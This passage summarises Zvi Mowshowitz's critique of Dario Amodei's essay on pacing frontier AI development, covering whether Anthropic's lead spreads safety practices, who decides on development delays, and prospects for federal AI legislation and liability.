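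Zvi Mowshowitz questions whether Anthropic should be setting an example at all. Amodei argues that Anthropic's good practices spread because rivals want to hire the same people. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them, and he finds that those companies soon take more interest in that practice. But he concedes that this works best for the leading company and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic therefore encourages others to race toward superintelligence as well as toward safety, and that even its own safety standards are badly inadequate. He sees little need for Anthropic to be first, since Amodei also accepts that a second-place company can influence its rivals.

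Letting companies choose how fast to go creates another problem. Anthropic picked the six weeks and the 14 days, and it will decide whether to extend them. It profits from its models, while people with no say in the decision share the risk. An agreement among the leading companies could be safer than one company's decision, but it could also protect them from new competitors.

Amodei thinks a federal bill should set a minimum standard and let states go further in most areas, and that companies should remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness even when they follow the rules. Mowshowitz agrees on both points. The Trump administration has preferred voluntary promises, but Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, Parekh reports. Trump could still veto a limit on the speed of AI development, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each house to override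 him.
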